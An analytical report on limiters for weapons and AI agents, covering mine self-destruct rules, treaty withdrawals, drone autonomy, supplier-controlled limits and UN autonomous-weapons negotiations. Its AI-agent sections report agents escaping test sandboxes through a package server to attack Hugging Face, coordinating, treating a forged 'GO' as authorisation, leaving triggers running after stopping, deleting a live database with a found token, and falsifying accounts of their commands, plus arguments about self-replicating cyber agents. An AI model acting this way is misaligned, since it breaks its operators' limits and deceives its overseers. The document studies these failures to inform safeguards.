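The latest published revision is an interim policy that US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued on 2 December 2025, when he also ordered a review. It has no express geographic limits, and commanders can authorise mines and notify Hegseth afterwards (Department of War, 2025). It still bans persistent mines, and every activated mine must be designed to self-destruct within 30 days and have a back-up. This rule also covers hand-laid mines, so it is stricter than Amended Protocol II in that respect.

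The rules that were dropped had kept commanders from using mines, while the one that remains also protects their troops. The department argues that such mines "reduce the risk to the Joint Force" as well as to civilians. This fits the idea that operators keep limits that benefit them, but there are more ordinary explanations. The protocol already requires these features in anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, and US scatterable mines already have them, so the rule adds little restriction. The 30-day ceiling is also twice the longest setting on most of those mines.

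The department also wants systems that commanders can switch on when a threat appears and off when it passes. These would avoid much of the trade-off between 30 and 120 days, but only while the radio link works.

Hegseth wanted a recommendation for a permanent policy within 90 days, by early March 2026. On 3 April, Human Rights Watch was still asking in its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) what the current policy was, and whether US forces had just used mines on a significant scale for the first time in decades.

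Pictures from a village near Shiraz in late March showed what appeared to be BLU-91/B mines, the anti-vehicle part of the Gator system. The village is about two kilometres from the reported entrance to an underground missile base. In *Is The U.S. Dropping Mines To Stop Iranian Missile Launchers?*, Altman, Trevithick and Rogoway (2026) explain that mines there would make military sense because bombing had not stopped Iran's mobile launchers from firing. They could not verify the mines' origin or Iran's claim that several people had died, and US Central Command declined to comment.

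If a launcher passed a given mine once every 20 days on average, the chance of one passing before the timer ran out would be 0.8% on Gator's 4-hour setting, 9.5% on the 48-hour setting and 53% on the 15-day setting. Anyone trying to close the base would want the 15-day setting, or would have to keep dropping new mines. The setting used on these mines isn't public. The timer also endangers villagers. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch pointed out in CBS News' *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines* that a mine could explode beside somebody who didn't know it was there.

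Automation could make short timers on mines less of a disadvantage. In May 2026 the US Army tested a driverless version of Volcano, a truck-mounted dispenser that can spread up to 960 mines over about 32 acres. *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, 2026) reports that it laid two minefields without human assistance. If nobody has to drive into danger to renew a minefield, an army loses less by letting the old one expire, though automation also makes it easier to lay the first one.

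### Leaving the Ottawa Convention

The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines that a victim sets off, even if a timer limits how long they stay active. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the convention in December 2025, followed by Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that no humanitarian disarmament treaty had lost so many members before.

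All five withdrawing states pointed to Russia or to worsening security. Estonia cited "the deteriorated security situation" (United Nations, *Estonia*, 2025), and Lithuania cited a fundamental change in the region since it joined in 2003 (United Nations, *Lithuania*, 2025). Finland cited an assessment of its defence needs after Russia's attack on Ukraine (Ministry for Foreign Affairs, *Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*). Poland was the most explicit about the limit's military drawbacks. It argued that membership put it at "a grave disadvantage" because hostile states might exploit its "legal and moral restraint" (United Nations, *Poland*, 2025). In 2020, the White House had used nearly the same words about US forces.

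This fits the view that states drop costly limits once they think they may have to fight an opponent without them. Russia never joined the Ottawa Convention. But a border with Russia doesn't by itself determine whether a state leaves, since Norway has one and is staying, according to Reuters' *Poland can mine border within 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit* (2026). The treaty still binds 162 countries, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

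Ukraine couldn't leave that way, because under the convention a state that is in an armed conflict when its six-month notice runs out remains bound until the conflict ends. Ukraine instead announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, and the other members replied that the treaty doesn't allow suspension. Landmine Monitor, a yearly report by campaigners for the ban, found that Ukraine had been using anti-personnel mines. So the rule kept Ukraine legally bound but didn't stop it from using mines. The rule also gives a state that expects a war a reason to leave before the war starts.

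Withdrawing from the treaty banning antipersonnel mines lifts the ban but doesn't determine how long new mines will stay live. Manila Bulletin's *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines and will use them* (2026) reports that, according to the official Paweł Zalewski, Poland plans to lay mines only if there is a "realistic threat of Russian aggression", because it doesn't want to close its own land to its citizens. Poland's leaders have to answer to the people its mines would endanger, which gives them a stronger reason for restraint than an army has when it scatters mines abroad. Prime Minister Donald Tusk expects Poland to be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours.

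Once the mines are in place, though, short timers become expensive because the mines must be replaced more often. Keeping a border closed for 360 days takes twelve sets of 30-day mines but only three sets of 120-day mines. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Finnish Defence Forces initiate anti-personnel landmine procurement and training*, Finland's stated considerations for its new mines, the first of which are due in 2027, include how many to stockpile and how quickly industry could make more. Timers aren't on the list, but it isn't complete, so Finland may have considered them too.

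The Finnish think tank SaferGlobe (2025) questioned whether Finland needed to leave the mine ban convention. If Finland wanted mines that soldiers could switch on and off electronically, these seemed very close to explosives the convention already allows. The objection is a good one if a soldier decides when the mine explodes, but it is weaker if the soldier only switches the mine on and a passer-by sets it off, because the convention bans mines that work this way. An army that has to hold a long border with few soldiers may want mines that passers-by set off.

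### Drones that lose their link

Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) reports that Russian forces have modified commercial quadcopters to scatter anti-personnel mines around Kherson, and mentions signs that Ukraine is making mines for drones to place. The drones' short battery life doesn't protect anyone from the mines they leave behind.

In the war, attack drones are much less effective if they must stop an attack when the radio link fails. The crew of a typical short-range attack drone steers it using video from its camera. The link is often weakest at the end of the attack, when the drone flies low and the target may have a jammer. Many drones can now finish the attack without the link. The operator marks a target on the video, and a small onboard computer keeps the drone pointed at it. Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities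 for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, estimated that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army that required a live link throughout the attack would need five times as many drones for the same number of hits.

Drones of this kind still have limits. A person chooses the target, the computer takes over only for the last stretch of the flight, and the battery runs down within minutes. These limits don't reduce the operator's effectiveness much, but the operator gives up the chance to call off the attack in the last few seconds.

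On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched 117 drones from trucks inside Russia to attack military airfields. It said that drones that lost their signal continued along a planned route with the help of AI, and that their warheads detonated when they reached the designated target. Tight limits suited the attackers, because a drone that hit the wrong aircraft or a shed would have been wasted.

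In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Whether or how its makers restrict the search area isn't public. If they don't, only its range and target recognition limit what it can attack.

Some of Ukraine's long-range drones have strayed into Finland and the Baltic states and embarrassed friendly governments, so Ukraine does have a reason to add a rule that makes their warheads safe outside Russia. But such a rule would let Russia disarm a drone heading for a Russian port by spoofing its navigation to show a position in Estonia. It isn't publicly known whether Ukraine has added one.

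### Limits that somebody else holds

A limit that the operator can switch off lasts only as long as the operator wants it. Ukraine, for example, can change the software in its own drones, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own mine policy. Limits controlled by a supplier can hold even when the operator badly wants them removed.

In December 2022 The Wall Street Journal reported that the United States had secretly modified the 20 HIMARS rocket launchers it had sent to Ukraine. They could no longer fire ATACMS, a missile with a range of up to about 300 kilometres, even if Ukraine obtained some from another country. Washington wanted to reduce the risk of a wider war with Russia. There is no public sign that Ukraine got around the modification, but it had no ATACMS to fire, so this is weak evidence that it would have kept the limit. Ukraine first used ATACMS in October 2023, after the United States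 had quietly delivered a shorter-range version. Washington must have lifted the restriction by then, unless Ukraine fired them from the related launchers that European countries had supplied.

Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, has a limit that works like a geofence, since terminals get no service outside the areas the company covers. In September 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea so that unmanned boats could attack Russia's fleet. (Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk originally said that he had switched off existing coverage, but Isaacson later corrected this.) A 2025 Reuters investigation found that Musk had also ordered a shutdown in parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in autumn 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

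Coverage limits can't separate two armies that face each other across a few kilometres. Russian forces had obtained Starlink terminals through intermediaries and were fitting some of them to drones. In February 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian government therefore introduced a whitelist that let only registered terminals work in Ukraine. Russian units lost their connections, and so did some Ukrainian units that had not registered in time. Ukrainian officials soon warned that Russians were pressing Ukrainians to register terminals for them, which the whitelist can't detect because it checks only whether a terminal is registered.

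NSO Group's limit has the same weakness. The Israeli company sells Pegasus, its phone spyware, to governments, and has long maintained that customers can't use it on US phone numbers. No foreign customer is publicly known to have got past the block. But in 2021 Apple warned at least nine State Department employees that someone had hacked their iPhones, reportedly with NSO's software. They worked in Uganda or on matters related to it, and their phones had foreign numbers. NSO could also lift the block itself. The New York Times reported in 2022 that the company had built a version called Phantom that could attack US numbers, and had demonstrated it to the FBI, which eventually decided not to use it.

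A supplier can lose control of a limit it builds in. Russian volunteers, for example, have distributed altered software, known as 1001, that removes the factory restrictions from DJI's consumer drones for use at the front.

| Limit | Who could lift it | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| HIMARS launchers that can't fire ATACMS | The United States | Apparently, but Ukraine had no missiles to test it with |
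| No Starlink coverage in Crimea | SpaceX | Yes, against a direct request |
| Starlink for registered terminals only | SpaceX and the Ukrainian government | Largely, though it also cut off some Ukrainian units |
| No Pegasus attacks on US numbers | NSO Group | Apparently, but it didn't cover Americans with foreign numbers |
| Factory restrictions on DJI drones | DJI, or anyone who can replace the software | No |

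Starlink's limits are the hardest for a user to remove because a terminal is useless without SpaceX's ongoing service. A drone keeps working without its maker, so someone with the drone and enough skill can replace its software. But the supplier may not care about bystanders either. Musk's refusal protected Russian warships and hindered people who were defending their own country.

Operators also look for ways to do without suppliers that restrict them. While the United States was still withholding long-range missiles, Ukraine began building its own long-range drones, and it alone decides what limits to put on them. The drones have since hit refineries more than 1,000 kilometres inside Russia, several times the range of the missiles Ukraine had asked for.

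## Can limiters bound an AI agent that chooses its own actions?

An operator who wants to keep a limit may still fail if the payload makes its own plans. An *AI agent* is a program built around an AI model that receives a goal, takes a step with a tool such as a web browser, reads the result and chooses the next step. Because nobody writes these steps in advance, they can't be checked before the agent runs.

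### What changes when the payload plans

Stuxnet recognised its target by measured features, such as the number of frequency converters. An agent's operator may instead define the scope in words, for example "disable the air-defence network but leave civilian services alone". The agent then has to interpret those words for every machine it finds. If a radar station and a hospital share a power supply, it is unclear whether the agent may cut it, and there may be nobody to ask.

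An agent can also pursue a permitted goal in a way nobody thought to forbid. In April 2026 a coding agent was working in a test environment at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the agent ran into a problem with its credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file and used the token to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. A token that worked only in the test environment would have prevented the damage, whatever the agent decided to do.

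Finally, an agent can write or copy programs, and these have the agent's limits only if the agent includes them. Suppose an agent has to stop after 30 days, and on day 29 it leaves a script on a server to repeat its last task every night. The script will keep running after the agent stops.

### Told rules and enforced bounds

A rule given to an agent as an instruction works only if the model interprets it correctly and complies. An enforced bound doesn't depend on the model, so a password that expires at midnight, a filter that passes traffic to only ten addresses, or a computing budget that somebody has to renew can stop an agent that has misread its instructions. But a bound can be enforced this way only if a simple mechanism can check it. A filter can check an address, but not whether shutting down the machine at that address would harm patients.

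Rules that an agent must choose to follow also fail differently from filters. An agent that complies with a rule in 99.9% of the decisions where it matters has a 39% chance of breaking the rule at least once in 500 such decisions. A filter blocks a forbidden address every time until the agent finds a flaw in it, after which it may block nothing.

AI agents broke rules they had been told to follow several times in 2026. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in October that its agents had submitted a federal form despite instructions not to. They had also sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. According to SOFX, Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, described rare cases of the model sending emails without permission in order to finish a task, and also described it aggressively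 acquiring authentication tokens. Acquiring tokens matters for enforced bounds too, because an agent that collects other people's tokens gains access its operator never gave it.

OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns from internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters story. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It would proceed without asking permission, sometimes trying to use outside tools and services even if that might be unsafe, and it wasn't always honest about what it had done. The two faults are worse together, because a user who can't trust the agent's account may never learn that it left its scope.

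A June 2026 study of AI penetration-testing tools, which look for weaknesses in a system with its owner's permission, found that the scope guardrails it examined did not keep the tools within their permitted scope.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases of agents acting clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its scope and deceived someone. The catalogue can't give a failure rate because nobody has counted the tasks that agents finished without trouble.

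### The attack on Hugging Face

In the best-documented case, the rules the agents were told to follow and the bounds enforced on them both failed. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The agents ran in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another. But they could all reach an internal server that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they exploited previously unknown flaws in that server to get onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report says its network controls blocked one agent at first, but the agent got around them through the package server.

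The agents attacked Hugging Face to pass their test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the attack were among those 198. Most agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but they expected the scoring program to reject it unless they had found it in the intended way, so they looked for details of the scoring program. OpenAI's version didn't check how they had found the answer, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

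Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents that joined realised that the attack was out of scope and unethical but took part anyway. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope", and continued. Other agents refused to take part.

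An agent can recognise a limit and still cross it, whereas a payload with an ordinary fingerprint check doesn't run without a match. Refusals also protect less when agents share what they find. If 99% of the 1,200 agents had refused, 12 would still have gone ahead, and one working break-in, once shared, would have been enough for all the agents.

Orders given in words are also easy to fake. One agent paused because its instructions did not cover attacking Hugging Face itself. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. In a weapon, requiring signed orders would stop such a forgery, but only if a mechanism outside the model checked the signature before letting the agent act.

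Some agents also set up automated triggers that sent information to the message board after the agents themselves had stopped running. Another agent noted that it had "diverged" from its original task to help the group. A draft rule against weapons altering their own mission would cover this sort of change.

The end of the agents' runs seems to have limited them more than the network controls did. By the morning of 12 July many runs had finished, including those of every central coordinator the researchers identified. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, though a lack of useful results also contributed. But other agents went on to attack OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, when the company began stopping the tests. A time limit on each agent does little if new agents keep starting and can read what earlier ones left behind.

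People had chances to stop the agents earlier. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

OpenAI later built a test and found that its normal product software and written instructions could make such attacks more than a hundred times less likely. This is good evidence that written rules help, but they don't bound the agents, because a hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven attackers out of 700. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of the models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic for a new kind of attack, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from this one.

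Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent another escape.

### Agents that mistook real targets for the exercise

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed this to a misconfigured test environment run by another company. The bound on the Claude models was missing by mistake, whereas OpenAI's agents had to break through an enforced one.

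Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006 in which a model could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The first review had missed some transcripts, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents.

In one of the incidents, the model seems to have misjudged where the exercise ended. SecurityWeek reports that 87% of its reasoning treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise, and only 1% raised the possibility that they belonged to somebody else. It never questioned whether it had permission, and the session ended only when it had used up its computing budget. Training a model to respect boundaries doesn't help much if the model mistakes outside systems for part of the exercise. A filter that allowed only the exercise's addresses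 would have stopped it.

### On an adversary's machines

The laboratories could at least switch off the computers running these models. Whether a military operator could do the same depends on where the agent's model runs. The model can stay on the operator's servers and send commands over the internet, or the operator can send a copy to run on machines inside the adversary's network.

| Bound | Model stays on the operator's servers | Model runs on the adversary's machines |
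|---|---|---|
| **Told rules** | The agent may misread or ignore them | The same |
| **Expiring credentials** | They cut off the operator's services, but not access the agent has stolen | The same, and the agent may no longer need those services |
| **Network restrictions** | The operator can filter the commands it sends out | Only the adversary's own filters remain |
| **Compute that must be renewed** | The operator can stop paying or switch it off | The agent can run for as long as it has machines |

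Keeping the model on the operator's own servers preserves most of the enforced limits, but the attack then needs a working link to the target. Cutting that link stops the model from sending further commands, much like a dead-man switch, though any program it has already installed may keep running. This design is also of little use against equipment isolated from outside networks, such as Stuxnet's target.

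A mixed design might keep some of the precision of older payloads. The agent would find its own way through the network, but only a separate, fixed payload with a fingerprint check could do damage. That works as long as the agent doesn't write destructive code or use the adversary's own tools to do the damage. At PocketOS, an agent needed only an ordinary token to do damage.

### The argument about military cyber agents

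Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that the loss of such bounds could be catastrophic. A MAICA is a fully autonomous AI agent that plans and carries out cyber operations for a state. Dubber and Lazar argue that a physical weapon that escapes control can do only limited harm, more like an industrial accident, because it still needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, while software needs none of these.

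They then argue that states will want MAICAs that target electricity, fuel and water supplies, because threatening these gives a state leverage. A state might also want a "cyber dead hand" that retaliates if an enemy destroys its leadership or cuts it off from the network. This is the opposite of a dead-man switch, because losing contact would start the attack instead of stopping it. Competition would push states to field such agents before testing them fully.

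The last step is replication. An agent on one rack of computers is as fragile as a single drone. If it copies itself across many networks, or splits its model among many machines with spare copies of each part, defenders have to find every copy or piece. Dubber and Lazar think defenders might never be sure they had found them all.

When they wrote, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a MAICA. They found AI tools for every stage of a cyberattack but thought these tools were weakest at the last stage, deciding autonomously how to carry out the mission.

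Dubber and Lazar understate how much an agent needs. Computing power is a kind of fuel, and a large model uses a lot of it. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, roughly a million times as much as NotPetya. Copying it over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 11 hours. Dubber and Lazar reply that thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of companies without being detected in time. They accept that a model split among distant machines would run slowly, but they call this an engineering problem that well-funded states could solve within a few years.

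Dubber and Lazar also consider the objection that such agents are too fragile. Large models make mistakes in unusual situations, and an adversary can feed them misleading data, so a MAICA might stall or attack the wrong thing. They answer that networks are easier to understand than battlefields, because computers exchange data in well-specified formats. They also point out that WannaCry and NotPetya caused more than $14 billion in damage without any ability to adapt. They concede that this does not fully answer the objection, but they think an agent only has to be robust enough.

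The two worms show that simple code can do enormous damage, but not that a complicated agent would keep working without supervision. The OpenAI incident is better evidence of that, because the company's agents worked for days, found unknown flaws and adapted when something blocked them. They also attacked Hugging Face because they misunderstood how their test worked. A confused agent may therefore carry on in the wrong direction instead of stopping, so fragility is no substitute for a limiter. The catastrophic version of the argument also depends on an agent being able to spread its own model across other people's machines, which the incident doesn't show.

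Dubber and Lazar want states to keep such agents from leaking or reaching proxies, defenders to develop ways to detect and disable them, and infrastructure to have manual back-ups. None of these three areas of action involves limits inside the agent. They also warn that somebody could rebuild a leaked agent from nothing but the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Any bounds that the original operator enforced from outside would then be gone.

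### A score for human control

In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) try to measure how much control a state keeps over autonomous cyber weapons. They define such a weapon as a system that, within a state's authorisation, selects targets from a set and chooses its own actions without real-time human approval of each engagement. It operates in one of six modes: loitering, adaptive, self-replicating, multi-stage, attribution-evading or hybrid.

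Each weapon gets a score between 0 and 1 on five dimensions, and the weighted total measures "meaningful human control".

| Dimension | What earns a high score | Weight | Stuxnet's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | Analysis of the system's behaviour before release | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Predict | A set of targets that the state can list in advance | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Override | An operator who can abort at any time | 0.30 | 0.29 |
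| Time | Hours between noticing an action and its becoming irreversible | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Audit | A lasting record that outsiders can review | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Stuxnet's total is 0.44. The pass mark depends on the target:

pass mark = 0.7 × π + 0.3 × (1 − 1/*R*)

Here π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target is civilian, and *R* is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm, which Nayak and colleagues set at 15. The pass mark is 0.875 if π is 0.85 and 0.98 for a wholly civilian target. All eleven real operations they scored fall short, with totals from 0.19 to 0.66. An imaginary, well-governed defensive system scores 0.91, enough to pass unless its targets are almost certainly civilian. But when three instances of a language model scored the same system independently, they gave it 0.80 to 0.82, and it failed.

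The paper describes the weights and the value of *R* as illustrative, so the totals mean little by themselves. The framework is useful mainly because it makes a state specify which kind of control it has. The paper also warns against relying on the total. A weapon with an override score of only 0.60 could still reach 0.88 if its other scores were perfect, so each dimension needs its own check.

The score doesn't fully account for built-in limiters. A strict fingerprint check might raise the "predict" score, but an expiry date that works without a communications link adds nothing to "override", the dimension with the most weight. An agent on an isolated network would score badly on "override" even if its limits were excellent.

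The eleven cases also provide little evidence about agents that plan. NotPetya and WannaCry followed fixed rules. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign inside American infrastructure, scored highest, but its operators typed commands by hand, according to the US government's 2024 advisory, so by the paper's own definition it probably shouldn't be on the list.

The proposed treaty clause makes a state responsible for harm that its weapon causes within the authorised parameters. The state is exempt if it shows that the weapon had passed the test and that the harm came from an action outside its programmed parameters. This could excuse a state whose weapon exceeds its limits, which an agent that finds its own routes is especially likely to do. The exemption wouldn't have applied to any of the eleven real operations, because none passed the test.

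### SecODD, a declared domain for defensive agents

Bounds are easier to enforce on an agent that defends its operator's own network. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) borrows an idea from self-driving cars, whose makers declare an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the car may drive itself. SecODD applies this to agents that respond to cyberattacks. The organisation declares which combinations of asset, time, data sensitivity and response it allows. It might let the agent isolate a test machine on a normal day but forbid it to cut off a customer service during maintenance.

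Spelling out the scope this way is much less vague than describing it in a sentence, but it takes work. Five classes of asset, four kinds of time window, three levels of data and seven responses make 420 combinations to allow or forbid.

The domain can also widen in an emergency. Strong signs of ransomware, combined with a recent integrity check, may temporarily let the agent isolate a live server that is normally outside its domain. An attacker who could fake both might get the agent to shut down the server, so the safety of this extra authority depends on how hard the evidence is to fake.

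Within the domain, the agent can be in one of four states: it can only advise, it can take reversible actions, it can take high-impact actions that somebody approved beforehand, or it is halted. Operators need at least two independent ways to halt it. SecODD also requires a log that the agent can't rewrite. Such a log is useful because agents sometimes misreport their actions. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts from OpenAI's agents and found that about 7% contained small falsifications of the commands the agents had run.

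Nobody has tested SecODD in a working security centre. Kang and colleagues applied it to two hypothetical failures. In one, an agent mistakes an approved bulk file transfer for ransomware and cuts off a customer service. In the other, a clock error makes legitimate logins look like an attack, and the agent locks accounts across the whole organisation. In both, the audit shows that the agent acted outside its declared domain, but only after the damage is done. The exercise shows how investigators could assign responsibility, but it doesn't show whether the controls would have stopped the agent in time.

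## What do rules require of limiters, and can anyone check them?

An organisation that adopts SecODD chooses its own limits, but a state at war must follow the law of armed conflict, which governs every attack, whatever the weapon. That law rarely requires a particular limiter. The main exceptions are for mines, torpedoes and cluster munitions. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons that release a few target-seeking submunitions only if each submunition has both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic self-deactivation feature.

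### What the law of armed conflict asks

The core rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Under the rule of *distinction*, attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. *Precautions* include checking the target, choosing weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and calling off an attack if the target turns out not to be military. The United States, Israel, Iran and Türkiye have not joined the treaty, but most lawyers regard these rules as customary law, which also binds states that are not parties.

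A limiter can reduce the danger of an attack enough to make it lawful. Suppose a loitering munition searches a district where ten civilian vehicles arrive every hour, and its target check misidentifies one in 1,000 of them as a military vehicle. If no real target appears, the chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle is about 1% in one hour and 21% in 24 hours. A commander might reasonably accept a 1% risk to destroy an important target, but not a 21% risk.

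The law names no mechanism partly because a commander could also lower the risk by checking targets better or picking an emptier area. A compulsory one-hour timer would achieve little over open sea and might be far too long in a crowded city. A general rule also covers weapons that nobody had thought of when states wrote it. However, it gives an outsider nothing to measure. An inspector with enough mines could test whether they meet the failure rates in Amended Protocol II, but no test shows whether a commander's search area was too large.

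Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to review new weapons and decide whether their use would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The state reviews its own weapon and doesn't have to publish the result. If a weapon passes only because it has a geofence, the result is valid only as long as the geofence stays in place.

### The December 2025 draft

States that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. In recent years a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) has worked on a "rolling text", which its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, listed several measures that amount to scope limiters. States should:

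- limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake by itself
- make sure that a weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission
- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" build in self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation
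- keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects

A stronger clause prohibited the use of autonomous weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited", as the law requires.

The words "and/or" weaken the third measure a lot, because a state could comply with a radio kill switch alone. An enemy who jammed the radio would then remove the only way to stop the weapon. If the wording were "and", every weapon would also need a mechanism that works without a radio link.

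The draft also set no numerical thresholds, such as a maximum duration or an acceptable failure rate. A weapon confined to an area the size of a province for three months would therefore have had limits on duration and area. Whether those limits were tight enough would again have depended on the general law.

### What the experts adopted

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21 compared the report with a draft from June. According to the magazine, the group had deleted the limit on the number of engagements, the clause on mission parameters, the clause on reviewing modifications to existing weapons, and the prohibition on weapons with effects that people can't anticipate and limit.

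| Clause in the December 2025 draft | Position in the adopted report |
|---|---|
| Limits on target types, duration and area | Probably kept |
| Limit on the number of engagements | Dropped |
| No significant change to mission parameters without a human | Dropped, apparently on the last evening |
| Deactivation "and/or" self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | Unconfirmed, but in the draft on 1 September |
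| Defined perimeter and military objects only | Unconfirmed |
| No use if effects can't be anticipated and limited | Dropped |
| Legal review of significant modifications | Dropped |
| No making or acquiring of weapons that can't be used lawfully | Dropped |

The limits in the first row were the least controversial. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* shows that the group had already asked states, in its 2023 report, to restrict target types, duration and scope. To delete these limits, the group would have had to go back on what it agreed then.

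The clause on mission parameters was still in the text late on the final day. According to a United Nations transcript of the last sitting before adoption, Türkiye's delegate said that "paragraph 36D" did not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had already authorised. The delegates were due to meet again at 7.30 that evening to finish the report. If Hankyoreh 21 is right, they deleted the clause after that.

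It's less clear what happened to the deactivation clause. It was still in the draft on 1 September, when Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to keep it. Two days later the chair explained the main changes in a new draft, and the transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) mentions no cut to the clause. So the clause probably lasted at least until the final day, when the heaviest cuts took place. Even if it survived, it matters whether it kept the words "and/or".

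Losing the limit on engagements matters little for a munition like the Harpy, which has one warhead, but more for a sentry gun or a drone with several missiles. Hankyoreh 21 gives the example of software that has learned to recognise fighters by the long object they carry, and so attacks civilians with umbrellas or crutches. A gun limited to two engagements would stop after two such mistakes until somebody approved more, but without the limit it could repeat them until it ran out of ammunition.

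The adopted report also defines lethal autonomous weapons. Aurel Sari explains in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that a combination of weapons and technology counts if it is *capable* of identifying, selecting and engaging a target by itself. A weapon with an autonomous mode therefore counts even if its owner always supervises it. It is less clear whether the weapon still counts if software locks that mode, since an update could unlock it. Sari also points out that a sensor network might count as part of a weapon, and then need a legal review, just because it could contribute to an attack.

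### The arguments over the deletions

According to Hankyoreh 21, Israel objected to the word "anticipated" and proposed keeping only "limited". Its delegates argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to estimate harm from the information available before an attack. They said it does not require the attacker to foresee the effects of the weapon itself, because unexpected things happen constantly in battle. The United States opposed the clause as a duplicate of another, which said states may use these weapons only in accordance with international law.

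Austria replied that the clause had long been in the text without objection and fully reflected existing law. Spain and Panama complained that delegations were asking for so many deletions after three years of discussion.

Israel has a point about the wording. Additional Protocol I prohibits weapons and methods whose effects an attacker can't limit as the law requires, and that rule doesn't mention anticipating them. But Austria has the better argument on the substance, because an attacker can't judge proportionality without a rough idea of what the weapon will do. The American objection makes sense as a point about drafting, but an engineer can test whether a weapon's effects stay within predicted bounds and can't do much with an instruction to obey international law.

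Russia's disagreement was more fundamental. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting, held the week after the report's adoption, that he or she saw no convincing reason for new restrictions or prohibitions on autonomous weapons, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Russia accepts that humans must control these weapons but wants each state to decide how. This makes the American argument about duplication less reassuring, because a general duty that each state interprets for itself is a weak substitute for a specific one.

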